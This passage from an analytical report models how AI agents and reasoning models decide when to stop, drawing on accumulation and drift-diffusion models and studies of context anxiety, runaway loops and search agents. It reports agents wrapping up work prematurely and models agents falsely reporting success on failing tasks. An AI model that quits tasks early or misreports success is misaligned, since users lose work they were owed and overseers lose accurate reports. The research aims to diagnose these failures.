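Text that has nothing to do with time can also make a model stop reasoning sooner. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated exchange, or together with a second problem. The models usually reasoned less with the added text than when the problem appeared alone, by as much as 74 per cent. On olympiad mathematics, the Shakespeare passage cut the reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from about 24,200 tokens to 11,900 and lowered its accuracy from 74 to 64 per cent.

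Most of the reduction in Qwen3-32B's reasoning came after the model first stated an answer. With the Shakespeare passage, it reached that point only 12 per cent sooner, but the reasoning that followed was 36 per cent shorter, so the model did less checking before it stopped.

The researchers then held the reasoning fixed and varied the amount of irrelevant text at the start of the prompt. They took nearly finished pieces of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 21 per cent of cases with no added text, 26 per cent with 128 added tokens and 46 per cent with 16,000. The word "wait", which often introduces a further check, appeared in 11, 10 and 5 per cent of cases respectively.

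Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the test in the opening example. The tendency to stop more than doubled even though the evidence in the reasoning was identical, so a fixed bound on an unchanged total cannot explain the result. But the irrelevant text may have raised the total by making the evidence seem stronger, rather than lowered the bound. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B how confident it was in the same set of partial solutions, it gave the highest rating to 41 per cent of them with no added text and 85 per cent with 16,000 tokens of added text.

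Instructions did little to counter the effect. A prompt asking for maximum effort lengthened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but the Shakespeare passage still cut it by 51 per cent, the same share as before. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples with irrelevant text largely restored the length of its reasoning, but such text still lowered its accuracy, so shorter reasoning did not fully explain the problem.

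### Context anxiety

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work prematurely as it approached its estimate of the limit of its context window, the most text it can take in at once. Engineers found this behavior in September 2025 and nicknamed it "context anxiety". The agent seemed to hurry because it misjudged how much room it had left.

Cognition ran into the same problem when it rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Sonnet 4.5. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) relays Cognition's account that the model was aware of its context length and summarized aggressively near the end. *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael) says Cognition found that the model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, giving precise but wrong numbers. Cognition's remedy involved enabling a million-token context window.

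In terms of the accumulation model, Sonnet 4.5 may have had a reasonable urgency signal but a wrong estimate of how close it was to its limit. An agent that is about to reach its limit should finish with less evidence than usual. If it believes the limit is closer than it is, the same policy makes it stop too early. In that case, correcting the estimate would be enough, and changing the urgency signal would be a mistake.

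One of Anthropic's observations fits poorly with the simplest version of this explanation, in which the agent judges its remaining room from the current length of the text. Anthropic's harness could compact a long conversation by summarizing the earlier parts. This should have helped such an agent, but it was not enough for Sonnet 4.5. A reset, in which a fresh agent started with an empty context and a structured note about the state of the work, did help. Perhaps the summary still indicated a long session, or perhaps the model's estimate did not depend on the current length.

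A rival explanation is that a long context makes agents stop sooner, whatever they believe about the limit. To separate the two explanations, an analyst could copy a coding run that has used 100,000 tokens, then tell one copy that the limit is 120,000 tokens and another that it is a million, while keeping the real limit the same. If the first copy wraps up sooner and leaves more tests failing, the believed limit matters. The analyst could then add irrelevant text to a third copy and raise its stated limit by the same amount, so that the stated remaining room is unchanged. If that copy also wraps up sooner, context length itself matters. If the mistaken-clock explanation is right, the model's own estimate of its remaining room should also predict stopping better than the true figure does.

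*Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behavior was gone when Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, and that the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic's other account says only that the behavior was largely removed. Since the harness had not changed, the difference must lie in the model, but the reports do not show whether Opus 4.5 had a better clock or less urgency.

Newer models show related behavior in when they summarize rather than when they stop. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) reports on agents that choose when to compact their conversation. When the instructions suggested waiting until 85 per cent of the context budget was used, Kimi typically first compacted at 84 per cent of a 128,000-token budget. Without that instruction, it did so at 29 per cent. DeepSeek, with a budget twice as large, typically first compacted at 83 per cent with the instruction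 and 40 per cent without it. Claude Opus almost never compacted with the instruction but typically did so at 16 per cent without it. GPT was less sensitive to the instruction.

The report also describes early compaction as context anxiety, but it can be a sensible way to manage context. With the same maximum context size, Kimi K3 processed 41 per cent fewer tokens in total when it managed its own context. An agent that compacts early also keeps working rather than giving up too soon.

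*Lost in Context* (2026) offers more direct evidence of harm, though only a correlation. On two kinds of puzzle, models that expressed worry about running out of room wrote shorter solutions and were less often correct. Harder puzzles could have caused both the worry and the errors. On the positive side, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) quotes Cognition's head of research calling Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. This is weak evidence because it is a customer's endorsement on the vendor's own site, and it does not measure premature stopping.

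### Urgency from within or from the prompt

Most of these effects look like responses to the prompt. GPT-5.1-chat-latest settled more often when its messages contained a countdown or a call for urgency, and Kimi let its context get nearly three times as full under one instruction. This does not rule out an internal signal, since people also respond to being hurried. But agents in the control negotiations rarely settled in time, even though they had the information an internal signal would need. They knew the limit, could see every message and had the rule for converting words into seconds.

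The effect of context length is the best candidate for an internal source of urgency. It appears without any mention of time and persists when models are told to think harder. It grows with the amount of text rather than with elapsed time, since a long passage at the start of a prompt triggers it before any work has begun. In an agent's run, every step adds text, so the effects of text and time would be hard to tell apart. Either could explain why the game-playing agents stopped after a typical amount of new input when they had seen no sign of success.

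Rodionov and colleagues measured when a model stops reasoning within one response, and nobody has yet shown that the same pressure makes an agent end its run. Compaction, in which the harness shortens the conversation by summarizing it, offers a way to test this. Just after compaction, the hazard of stopping should drop if the amount of text drives stopping, but continue to rise if elapsed steps do. The summary would have to preserve the evidence, or the agent might carry on only because it had lost its reasons to stop. Even then, distinguishing a collapsing bound from urgency gating would also require varying the order of the evidence.

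## Fitting the models and ruling out rival explanations

Editing a countdown or a search result tests one prediction at a time, while fitting complete models to the same runs shows which rule best predicts the full set of decisions to stop or continue. Several rules without a falling bound produce runs that look as though the bound fell, so an analyst has to fit those rules too and collect data on which the rules' predictions differ.

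### The rival rules

Suppose an agent has a budget of 12 actions and a search tool that may be broken. Each useless result adds 1 to its total evidence for giving up, and each useful result subtracts 4. The table lists seven rules, each set to stop after six results if all six are useless. The last three columns show how many results the agent sees before stopping.

| Rival | Rule for stopping | All useless | First useful, rest useless | All useless, budget of 24 |
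|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Probability of 1/6 after every result | 6 on average | 6 on average | 6 on average |
| Clock | After six results | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Deadline | When half the announced budget is gone | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Run of failures | After six useless results in a row | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Fixed bound | When the total reaches 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Collapsing bound | When the total reaches 9 minus half the number of results | 6 | 10 | 6 |
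| Leaky accumulator | Keeps 80% of the old total at each step and stops at 3.4 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

We can't tell which stopping rule an agent uses from runs in which every result is useless. Including one useful result at the start lets us distinguish most of the rival rules, and a larger budget lets us distinguish the deadline from the clock. A collapsing bound could also depend on the steps left rather than the steps taken. If so, the larger budget would delay the stop from six results to ten.

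Small changes in the settings can erase these differences. If the leaky accumulator's threshold is 3.5 instead of 3.4, it stops after ten results when the first is useful, just as the collapsing-bound model does. Changing the order of the evidence then distinguishes the two. If the useful result comes sixth instead of first, the collapsing-bound agent still stops after ten results. The leaky agent doesn't, because some of the evidence from the earlier useless results has leaked away. Its total is only 3.35 after twelve results, and the harness cuts it off.

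### The fitting procedure

The analyst first turns each rule into a probability of stopping. A rule that always stops at exactly the same point gives zero probability to a run that ends one step early, so a single stray run would refute it. A softer version of the bound avoids this:

log [ h(t) / (1 − h(t)) ] = k (x(t) − b(t))

Here h(t) is the hazard of stopping at step t, x(t) is the evidence total, b(t) is the bound, and k sets how sharp the bound is. With k = 2, the agent stops half the time when its total is at the bound, 12 per cent of the time when it is one unit below, and 88 per cent when it is one unit above. The fixed-bound and collapsing-bound models differ only in b, while the leaky accumulator changes how x is summed. The clock rule replaces x(t) with the number of steps taken, the deadline rule with the number of steps left, and the run-of-failures rule with the current number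 of useless results in a row.

The second step is to simulate runs from each rule with known settings, fit the same rule to them, and check that the fit recovers those settings. This shows whether the planned data are enough to answer the question. For example, when every result is useless, a fixed bound at 6 with k = 3 and the collapsing bound in the table with k = 2 both give log odds of 3t − 18, so no number of such runs could distinguish them. After a useful first result, the log odds are 3t − 33 for the fixed bound and 3t − 28 for the collapsing one, so the difference becomes measurable.

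The analyst should also fit every rule to the runs simulated from each rule, and count how often the rule that generated the runs fits best. As a related check, *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) changes one parameter of its model at a time and shows that each change produces a distinct pattern in simulated games.

These simulations and fits are easy to compute when an agent's evidence is recorded at every step, but harder when only the choice and the time are known. Researchers increasingly train neural networks for the harder case. Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, trained one network that can fit more than 14 billion variants of three families of accumulation model. Raising the number of decisions from 200 to 1,000 reduced its error in recovering parameters by 31 to 40 per cent. Some parameters remained hard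 to recover, including how much the drift varies between decisions, one of the main rival explanations to a falling bound. Huang and colleagues also point out that recovering a model's parameters accurately does not show that the model is right.

Third, the analyst finds the settings that make the observed runs most probable. The analyst treats capped runs the same way as for the constant hazard, except that the hazard now varies from step to step.

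Leaving out the capped runs would distort any comparison of successes and failures. *DeployBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can get the software behind research papers working, covers 255 runs. The agents ended 161 of these themselves, and 63 per cent of those failed. The other 94 hit a limit on time or steps, and 84 per cent of those failed. Dropping the capped runs would remove 44 per cent of all failures and make failed runs look shorter than they are, because the dropped runs went on as long as the limits allowed.

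Finally, each fitted rule has to predict stops in conditions it was not fitted to. An analyst might fit the rules to runs with a budget of 12, predict the stops under a budget of 24, and sum the log probabilities each rule assigned to what happened. This guards against a flexible bound that merely fits noise. It is best to settle the analysis before looking at the new data, as Zheng and colleagues did when they developed their regressions on AutoLab and ran them unchanged on FrontierSWE.

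Success rates can't replace this comparison because they don't show which stopping rule the agents followed. Zhang and colleagues calculated that their unaided agents scored 6 to 13 percentage points below the best fixed cap or run-of-failures rule chosen in hindsight. That gap measures how much the agents' stopping decisions lowered their scores.

### How a fixed bound can look like a falling one

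Consider an agent with a fixed bound of a = 2 and noise of s = 1. Half its tasks are easy, with a drift of 0.5, and half are hard, with a drift of 0.1. The formulas for the drift-diffusion model give these results:

| | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 88% | 3.05 |
| Hard tasks | 60% | 3.95 |
| All correct runs | | 3.41 |
| All wrong runs | | 3.74 |

Wrong runs last longer on average although the bound never moves, because most of the errors come from the hard tasks.

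The difference disappears within a single task. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that, with a constant drift and a fixed symmetric bound, the time taken does not depend on the choice made. Every path that ends at the wrong bound is the mirror image of a path of the same length that ends at the correct one. The drift makes the wrong path less probable by a factor of exp(2va/s²), which is 7.4 for the easy tasks. This factor is the same for short and long paths, so correct and wrong runs have the same distribution of lengths. If the bound falls, the factor shrinks over time and errors become more common among late decisions.

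Differences in the bound have the opposite effect. Suppose the drift is always 0.5, but half the runs come from a hasty agent with a bound of 1 and half from a cautious agent with a bound of 3. Correct runs then last 3.47 on average and wrong runs only 1.60, because the hasty agent makes most of the errors. An analyst who pooled the two agents might conclude that the bound rises.

Huang and Xiao found that pooling their game-playing sessions across models, games and levels of reasoning effort repeatedly produced patterns that no single combination supported, so they reported performance separately for each combination.

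### Longer failures in reasoning models

Comparing attempts at the same item is therefore a natural way to look for a falling bound. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, made such a comparison by reanalyzing public data from people and from models that write out their reasoning. The main task was a set of 400 visual puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule behind some example grids and applies it to a new one. Wang measured duration in seconds for people and in reasoning tokens for models, and took logarithms so that only relative differences mattered. The regression was

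log(duration) = item effect + solver effect + β × correct + β_M × (correct and a model)

The item effect removes each puzzle's average difficulty, and the solver effect accounts for differences in average duration between models. The last coefficient measures how the gap between successes and failures differs between models and people.

That coefficient was −0.66 (95 per cent interval −0.81 to −0.50), which means the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people. When Wang analyzed the two groups separately, successful human attempts were about 27 per cent longer than failed ones on the same puzzle, and successful model traces were about 21 per cent shorter. The pattern was similar but weaker for a set of questions about everyday physical and social situations, with a coefficient of −0.41.

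A falling bound would produce the result for models, but the data cannot establish that the bound falls. They include only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between a model that solved the puzzle and a different model that did not. The puzzle may suit the first model better, giving it a higher drift. As in the earlier example with drifts of 0.5 and 0.1, a fixed bound could then also make the failures longer. Successes were also scarce, with QwQ-32B solving only 20 of the 400 puzzles.

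The human result has a similar weakness. The data do not identify the participants, so careful people may have taken longer and solved more puzzles, like the cautious agent with the higher bound. Wang suggests instead that people leave early when further work seems unpromising. Some failures fit this explanation, as the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Accounting for the number of edits halved the gap between human successes and failures.

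The third task, on relational reasoning, is an exception. When Wang fitted people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups. In a joint fit on the 58 items they shared, successful attempts were longer for people but shorter for models, and the coefficient was −0.97. The direction of the result for models therefore depends on how the analysis estimates each item's difficulty. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, too few to determine which direction is correct.

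Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for differences between models. They had ten models answer each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions 16 times. They subtracted the average for each question and compared each model's attempts only with its own other attempts. For most models, shorter traces were more often correct, especially on the harder mathematics problems. On easier problems the pattern was mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces.

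Even this comparison does not hold the drift constant, because attempts at the same question can go well or badly from the start. Feng and colleagues had a language model convert each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the abandoned ones. The share of abandoned steps predicted errors more consistently than trace length did. When they removed abandoned branches from traces that had led to wrong answers and let the models continue, accuracy rose substantially, so an abandoned branch seems to harm the reasoning that follows it. An equal mix of good and bad starts on one question would again produce the times of 3.41 and 3.74. An experimenter could hold the start constant by having the model continue one partly finished trace many times, then comparing the correct and wrong continuations.

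Wang proposes a different experiment that would randomly assign token budgets to repeated attempts and measure accuracy at each budget. It would show how much extra reasoning helps, and so whether the additional successes justify the long failures. It would not reveal the model's own decision bound, because the experimenter would choose when the reasoning stops.

### Trace length as a measure of effort

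All of these comparisons assume that a longer trace means more deliberation, which researchers dispute. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that, across seven tasks, problems that take people longer also lead reasoning models to produce longer traces. According to Wang, Vankov and colleagues found in reply that raising the reasoning effort hardly changed accuracy in five of six tasks, and Hu argued that the text may not record at all how much effort the thinking took.

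Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a trace of the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to solve it. The number of A* steps is an exact measure of the work a maze requires. On new mazes of the same kind, the length of the model's own trace roughly followed this number. On mazes with a different structure, the relationship weakened or vanished. The model found a valid path on only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, the easiest problems of all, and on some of them it kept writing until it reached its length limit.

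In this model, which was trained only on mazes, trace length reflected how familiar a maze was more than how hard it was. Large general models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to infer drift or effort from length alone. For an agent, counting steps that have a recorded result avoids part of the problem, because the analyst can score what each step adds.

### Recovering the bound from choices and times

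Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020) proved in *Testing the drift-diffusion model* that, if the drift is constant, the choices and decision times on a single repeated task determine the drift and the bound at every moment. An analyst therefore does not need to guess the shape of the bound.

The proof reuses the reasoning behind the earlier formulas for accuracy and mean time. With noise of s = 1, the log odds of being right are 2v times the bound. If p(t) is the accuracy of decisions made at time t, the bound is therefore

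b(t) = log [ p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ] / 2v

This gives the shape of the bound but not its scale, because v is still unknown. Since the average final position is v times the average duration, the drift is

v = √( I / 2T )

where T is the average duration and I is the average of (2p(t) − 1) × log [ p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ] over all decisions. In the easy tasks above, accuracy is 88 per cent at every moment, so the log odds are always 2 and I is 1.52. The average duration is 3.05, which gives a drift of 0.5 and a constant bound of 2, as it should.

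The result depends on strong assumptions. The drift must be constant, nonzero and the same in every repetition. The two bounds must be equally far from the start, the repetitions must be independent, and there can be no random delay before or after deliberation. If the easy and hard tasks are mixed, accuracy is 76 per cent for decisions at time 1 and 69 per cent at time 10. The formula then gives a bound that falls by about a third, although the true bound is fixed.

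Fudenberg and colleagues built a test that can catch such errors by checking whether the calculated drift and bound also reproduce the whole distribution of decision times. The test needs a lot of data. They simulated sets of 1,000 decisions from the constant-hazard rival, a process that stops at a constant rate regardless of evidence. At the 5 per cent level, the test rejected the accumulation model every time when the analysis assumed a fixed bound, but only 28 per cent of the time when the bound could change slope twice. With 250 decisions and the same flexibility, the test wrongly rejected a true accumulation model 17 per cent of the time instead of 5.

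Agents violate several of these assumptions. An edit can change the drift halfway through a run, and the done bound and the give-up bound need not be equally far from the start. Agents also spend steps on installing software or writing a summary. These steps resemble what psychologists call non-decision time, the part of a response spent on seeing the stimulus and pressing the key. Rasanan, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Non-decision time-informed collapsing threshold diffusion model*, made a falling bound easier to identify in people by measuring this time separately. For agents, an analyst could label the setup and write-up steps in the log and leave them out of the step count.

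### When the wrong model finds a strategy that isn't there

Researchers who fit a model without a falling bound can mistake the bound's effects for something else. Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose the more valuable of two pairs of images. The original researchers had fitted a model with bounds that stayed fixed within each choice, and concluded that people deliberately lower their bound when a choice is hard.

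Ritz and colleagues reproduced that finding with a similar model, but the model predicted far too many slow responses. Letting the bound fall at the same rate in every trial greatly improved the fit. In the best model, harder choices had slightly higher bounds, if anything. Hard choices take longer, so they end when the falling bound is already low. A model that allows only fixed bounds can fit this only by giving hard choices a lower bound, which explains the original result.

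In the reanalysis, people also chose faster when both pairs were valuable, and the best drift-diffusion model explained this with a lower bound. But the researchers then fitted a different kind of model, in which each option has its own leaky total and the totals suppress each other. Its bound fell over time but did not depend on the values, and it explained the data better. When the researchers simulated choices from this model and fitted the drift-diffusion model to those choices, the fitted model showed both adjustments of the bound, although the simulation contained neither.

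An analyst could easily make the same error with agents. Fitting one fixed bound to easy repairs and another to hard ones might suggest that the agent accepts weaker evidence on hard repairs, when it actually uses the same falling bound for both. Also, if the analyst's score is a noisy measure of the evidence the agent took in, the evidence will seem to matter less than it does. The step number will seem to matter more, because evidence usually builds up as steps pass. The agent's stopping will then seem to depend more on a clock or a collapsing bound than it does.

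Simulations can reveal a bias in the model comparison itself. When Ritz and colleagues simulated data with fixed bounds, their procedure still tended to favor a falling bound. This bias was about a tenth as large as the preference in the real data, so their conclusion held, but a slight preference for a falling bound would have been weak evidence. A falling bound was also to be expected with a 750-millisecond deadline, so the result does not settle the wider dispute about whether people use fixed bounds.

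### The dataset that is missing

Searches up to early December 2026 found no study that fits a collapsing-bound model to complete agent runs. Several studies come close, but each lacks something different.

Huang and Xiao's race model is the closest. They drew on an inventory of 1,110 sessions, and a separate, preregistered hazard analysis agreed with the model. But the model has no falling bound, and it reduces the evidence to whether the agent has yet seen a sign of success. A good agent can also make one of the model's parameters impossible to estimate. GPT-6 Astra ended 14 sessions by itself, all after such a sign, so those sessions don't show how long it would work without one.

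*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* has far more data, with 84,540 episodes from eight model families. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either take a small reward and end the episode or wait for a larger one at the end. No evidence about a task arrived while it waited, so the fitted model uses only elapsed time and the experimental conditions. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* fits a model in which evidence builds up in an imperfect memory, but the number of rounds in each game is fixed, so the agent never decides when to stop.

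Researchers could partly fit the models to two collections of coding runs. Chen and colleagues marked the step at which the evidence became sufficient in most of their blocked runs, and they plan to release all 19,371 runs. The collection has almost exactly one run for each combination of task, fault, model and set of tools, so no situation is repeated. The mark also shows only whether the evidence was sufficient, not how strong it was at each step. Zheng and colleagues have scores for nearly every piece of work submitted on AutoLab, but at most three runs of each model on each task.

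A suitable dataset would come from one agent, in one harness, repeating the same tasks many times. The experimenter would control the strength and order of the results, as Zhang and colleagues did with their broken search tool. Each result should be weak evidence, such as a check that is right 60 per cent of the time. The agent would need a clear way to submit and another to give up. Announced budgets should vary at random, and some runs should have none. The log should record a judgment of each result made on a scratch copy, why the run ended, the tokens and time used, and every point where the harness shortened the conversation.

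Copying runs partway through would sharpen the comparison. Huang and Xiao paused sessions and resumed each one as two branches. Both branches received the same message, but one kept testing its program on the old set of games while the other received a new set. With Claude Fable 5, the new set led to a better final program in all nine completed pairs, by 12.4 percentage points on average. The same branching would suit the earlier test that edits only the number of checks left.

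The test needs a manageable number of runs. If an agent with the same total evidence stops 20 per cent of the time early in a run and 40 per cent of the time late, about 80 decisions at each point would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If one run in ten reaches that total late, collecting 80 late decisions would take about 800 runs. This rise would be evidence for a collapsing bound only if the leaky accumulator, the clock and the deadline rule all predicted stopping less well than the collapsing bound did on held-out budgets and orders of evidence.

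## Diagnosing runs that go on too long or end too early

Even without a full fit, the accumulation model can help explain why a particular agent stops at the wrong time. The agent may continue after further steps are no longer worth taking (a runaway) or stop while they still are (a premature termination). The model can produce both errors, and different faulty settings leave different patterns in a log. The percentages and step counts in the next two subsections are predictions from the model's formulas, not measurements of agents.

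### What a give-up bound changes

Suppose a coding agent adds up evidence that its repair works, and its only bound is a "done" bound at 3. The noise is 1, and the drift is −0.25 per step because the repair is going badly. The total tends to move away from the bound, but a lucky series of results can still bring it there.

To find how often this happens, consider exp(0.5x), where x is the total. (In general, the quantity is exp(−2vx/s²).) Its average stays at its starting value of 1, because the noise raises it exactly as fast as the drift lowers it. It equals exp(1.5) in runs that reach the bound and shrinks toward zero in runs that never do. If p is the share of runs that reach the bound, then

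p × exp(1.5) = 1, so p = exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

The agent therefore falsely reports success in 22 per cent of runs, after 12 steps on average, and never stops in the other 78 per cent. Someone who looked only at the runs that the agent ended itself would see a report of success in every one.

A give-up bound at −3 ends every run. The runs that reach it contribute exp(−1.5) to the average, so

p × exp(1.5) + (1 − p) × exp(−1.5) = 1, so p ≈ 0.18

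False reports fall to 18 per cent, and the mean decision time is 7.6 steps by the earlier formula. But the bound also makes the agent abandon some tasks that are going well. With a drift of +0.25 and no give-up bound, the agent would finish all such tasks. With the bound at −3, it abandons 18 per cent of them because of bad luck early on. The table shows other positions for the give-up bound.

| Give-up bound | False reports on failing tasks | Mean steps on failing tasks | Promising tasks abandoned |
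|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | No limit | 0% |
| −9 | 22% | 25.4 | 1% |
| −6 | 21% | 16.3 | 4% |
| −3 | 18% | 7.6 | 18% |
| −1.5 | 13% | 3.6 | 41% |

Even a distant give-up bound prevents runaways while causing few tasks to be abandoned, but it hardly reduces false reports, which depend mainly on the done bound. With the give-up bound at −3, raising the done bound from 3 to 6 cuts false reports from 18 to 4 per cent, but promising tasks take 16.3 steps on average instead of 7.6.

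Uninformative evidence becomes a problem when the bounds are far from the starting point or one is missing. With bounds at 3 and −3 and no drift, a run lasts only nine steps on average. With only the done bound at 3, 24 per cent of runs without drift would still be going after 100 steps, and 8 per cent after 1,000.

### How the same model stops too early

An agent with both bounds can still stop too early if one of its settings is wrong. The next table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time, again with a drift of −0.25 on failing tasks and +0.25 on promising ones.

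| Agent | False reports on failing tasks | Promising tasks abandoned | Mean steps on failing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds at 3 and −3 | 18% | 18% | 7.6 |
| Done bound lowered to 1 | 54% | 10% | 3.3 |
| Total starts at 2 instead of 0 | 59% | 3% | 5.9 |
| Every result counted twice | 32% | 32% | 2.2 |

A low done bound and a biased start produce almost the same number of false reports, so distinguishing them requires looking at give-ups too. An agent that starts out expecting success needs more evidence of failure before it gives up. Counting every result twice has the same effect as halving the distance to both bounds, so the agent also gives up too easily. The formulas treat evidence as arriving continuously, so the shortest times are approximate.

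### Causes and tests

The table lists the main causes of each failure. An intervention confirms a cause only if it affects the runs we would expect it to affect if that were the cause, and changes them as expected. For example, a cap on steps shortens every run that goes on too long, whatever the cause, so it can't help identify the cause.

| Cause | Signature in the log | Intervention that would confirm it |
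|---|---|---|
| **Runaway** | | |
| No give-up bound | The agent submits when work goes well but never gives up, however bad the evidence | Add a clear way to give up; runs with the worst evidence should end first |
| Drift near zero | Results conflict or carry little information, and the total stays near its start | Supply one decisive check; the run should end soon afterwards |
| Forgetting | Only recent results affect stopping, and the agent returns to old queries | Keep a record of all results in view; the agent should stop sooner |
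| Evidence does not reach the action | The agent judges results correctly but continues anyway | Show the agent its own total; stopping should not change |
| **Premature termination** | | |
| Low bound | The agent submits with modest confidence that matches its accuracy | Raise the penalty for errors; confidence and accuracy at submission should both rise |
| Biased start | The agent favors an answer before seeing evidence for it | Use a matched task where the favored answer is wrong; the agent should still lean toward it |
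| Double-counted or overrated evidence | Confidence at submission exceeds accuracy | Remove duplicates or correct the weights; the agent should submit later |
| Mistaken urgency | Stops cluster near a limit that the agent wrongly believes is close | Correct the belief about the limit; stops should move later |

Forgetting can make a bound unreachable. If each useless result adds 1 to the total and the agent keeps 80 per cent of the old total at each step, the total approaches 5 but never passes it. A give-up bound of 6 would therefore never stop the run.

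Earlier experiments already apply two of these tests. Zhang and colleagues found that the small models they tested ignored a running count of useless results, which is evidence against forgetting as the explanation. Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing back blocked tasks, and its success suggests that a give-up bound was missing, although the instructions that came with the tool may also have had an effect.

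### Loops that the agent did not choose

Some runs go on too long because of ordinary programming faults. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 public agent projects for "infinite agentic loops", paths through a program that can keep calling a language model or a tool without an effective limit. Their software maps how each program's parts call one another, finds the cycles, and checks whether a limit covers each one. A language model then discards unlikely cases, and the researchers review the rest by hand.

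They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, or 0.7 per cent of those searched. In one project, the code requests a plan from a language model and repeats the request until it can read the reply. It ignores reading errors and has no limit on attempts, so the loop would run forever if the model kept producing malformed plans. An assistant published by NVIDIA checks whether the model has returned a tool call or usable text. If not, it adds an instruction to give a real output and tries again, also without a limit.

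An accumulation model would be the wrong tool for these two cases, because the code continues the loop regardless of what evidence the language model has seen. The researchers listed termination controlled by the language model as a cause in only 26 of the 68 loops. In one of these, a program keeps running as long as the language model requests another web search. A missing or distant decision bound in the language model could contribute to that loop, but the code alone cannot show which it is.

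All 68 loops lacked a strong limit, but this follows from how Hou and colleagues defined a confirmed case. Their count is probably too low, because two comparison methods found seven loops the software missed. They analyzed code without running it, so the study shows that these programs could loop forever but doesn't measure how often they do. It also excludes agents that make no progress in ways the code does not reveal.

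An analyst should therefore first check whether the model produced a final message to end the run. If the log shows another call after that message, the fault is in the harness. The analyst should also check that the limit covers the whole loop, because a ten-turn limit on an inner agent won't end the run if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent.

### Searches that have run dry

The clearest evidence about runs where the agent actually chooses to continue comes from search tasks. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six agents on 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had marked which documents were relevant to each question and which were enough to answer it, so the researchers could see whether each search had added anything. They counted each search, together with any pages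 the agent opened before the next one, as one episode.

Between 78 and 94 per cent of episodes added no new relevant document. Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. On average, the last new relevant document arrived at most seven episodes later in failed runs than in successful ones, so most of the extra length came after that document. In 48 to 64 per cent of failed runs, the agent never found a document that was enough to answer the question.

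Five of these six agents rarely repeated themselves, issuing a query nearly identical to the previous one at most 1.5 per cent of the time. The sixth, gpt-oss-120b, did so 5.0 per cent of the time and was also the least accurate. Tongyi DeepResearch at first appeared to repeat itself almost as often, but most of its repeats were calls that the harness had rejected because of their format. The measure compares each query only with the one before, so it would miss an agent that returned to a query from 20 steps earlier. The low rates therefore suggest that the agents seldom forgot the query they had just made, but they may still have forgotten earlier ones.

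Liu and Zhu call the long tail "rational continuation under failed retrieval", meaning that the agent keeps searching because it still has no answer. The model predicts this for an agent with a done bound and no effective give-up bound, but the data cannot show that the give-up bound is missing. Every question had an answer in the collection, and searches carried no penalty up to a limit of 128 turns, so a well-designed agent might also have continued. To identify a missing bound, an experiment would need to include questions with no answer and reward the agent for saying so.

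For such questions, *HopRefusalBench* (2026) marks the first turn at which the agent has enough evidence to refuse and counts the tool calls after it. Because the correct ending is a refusal, these calls are more direct evidence of a weak or missing give-up bound.

Counting relevant documents can also make useful work look wasted. One question in Liu and Zhu's study required agents to identify a state bird from clues such as the height of the capitol building. Kimi K2.6 made 37 searches, trying one state after another until it reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird. Ruling out a state provides evidence, even if it adds no relevant document. GLM 5.1 made 38 searches on the same question, but it misread a clue, settled on a region of India, and fitted the other clues to that answer. The length of the run alone would not have revealed this error.

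The same agent can stop too late in one run and too early in another. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent trained by reinforcement learning that found the right answer at step 7 of one run, then made more than ten additional searches. In other runs, it committed to an answer on partial evidence. The paper suggests that the extra searches can be a way to increase confidence, which would mean the agent has a high done bound. But the agent might also have failed to notice that it had the answer. Asking for its best answer and its confidence in a scratch copy of the run after step 7 would distinguish these explanations.

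Agents often seem not to notice useful evidence they have retrieved. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tracked four models after they retrieved evidence that supported the right answer. The evidence appeared in their reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25 to 32 per cent of the time. In the other cases, it may never have entered the total, though models can use evidence without writing about it, so the true rate of use may be higher. The search agents tested by Zhang and colleagues instead judged each result accurately but did not act on their judgments.

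*The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026) tested a way to detect an exhausted search without asking the agent. Its harness measures how many words a new query shares with recent ones and what fraction of the returned passages are new to the agent. If queries remain similar and few passages are new for several rounds, the harness makes the agent answer. This saved up to 39 per cent of tokens without reducing accuracy, so many of the avoided searches were not worth running. The result does not show why the agents kept searching. The test could also miss an exhausted search by an agent like Kimi, which often changes its query completely and might find nothing useful each time.

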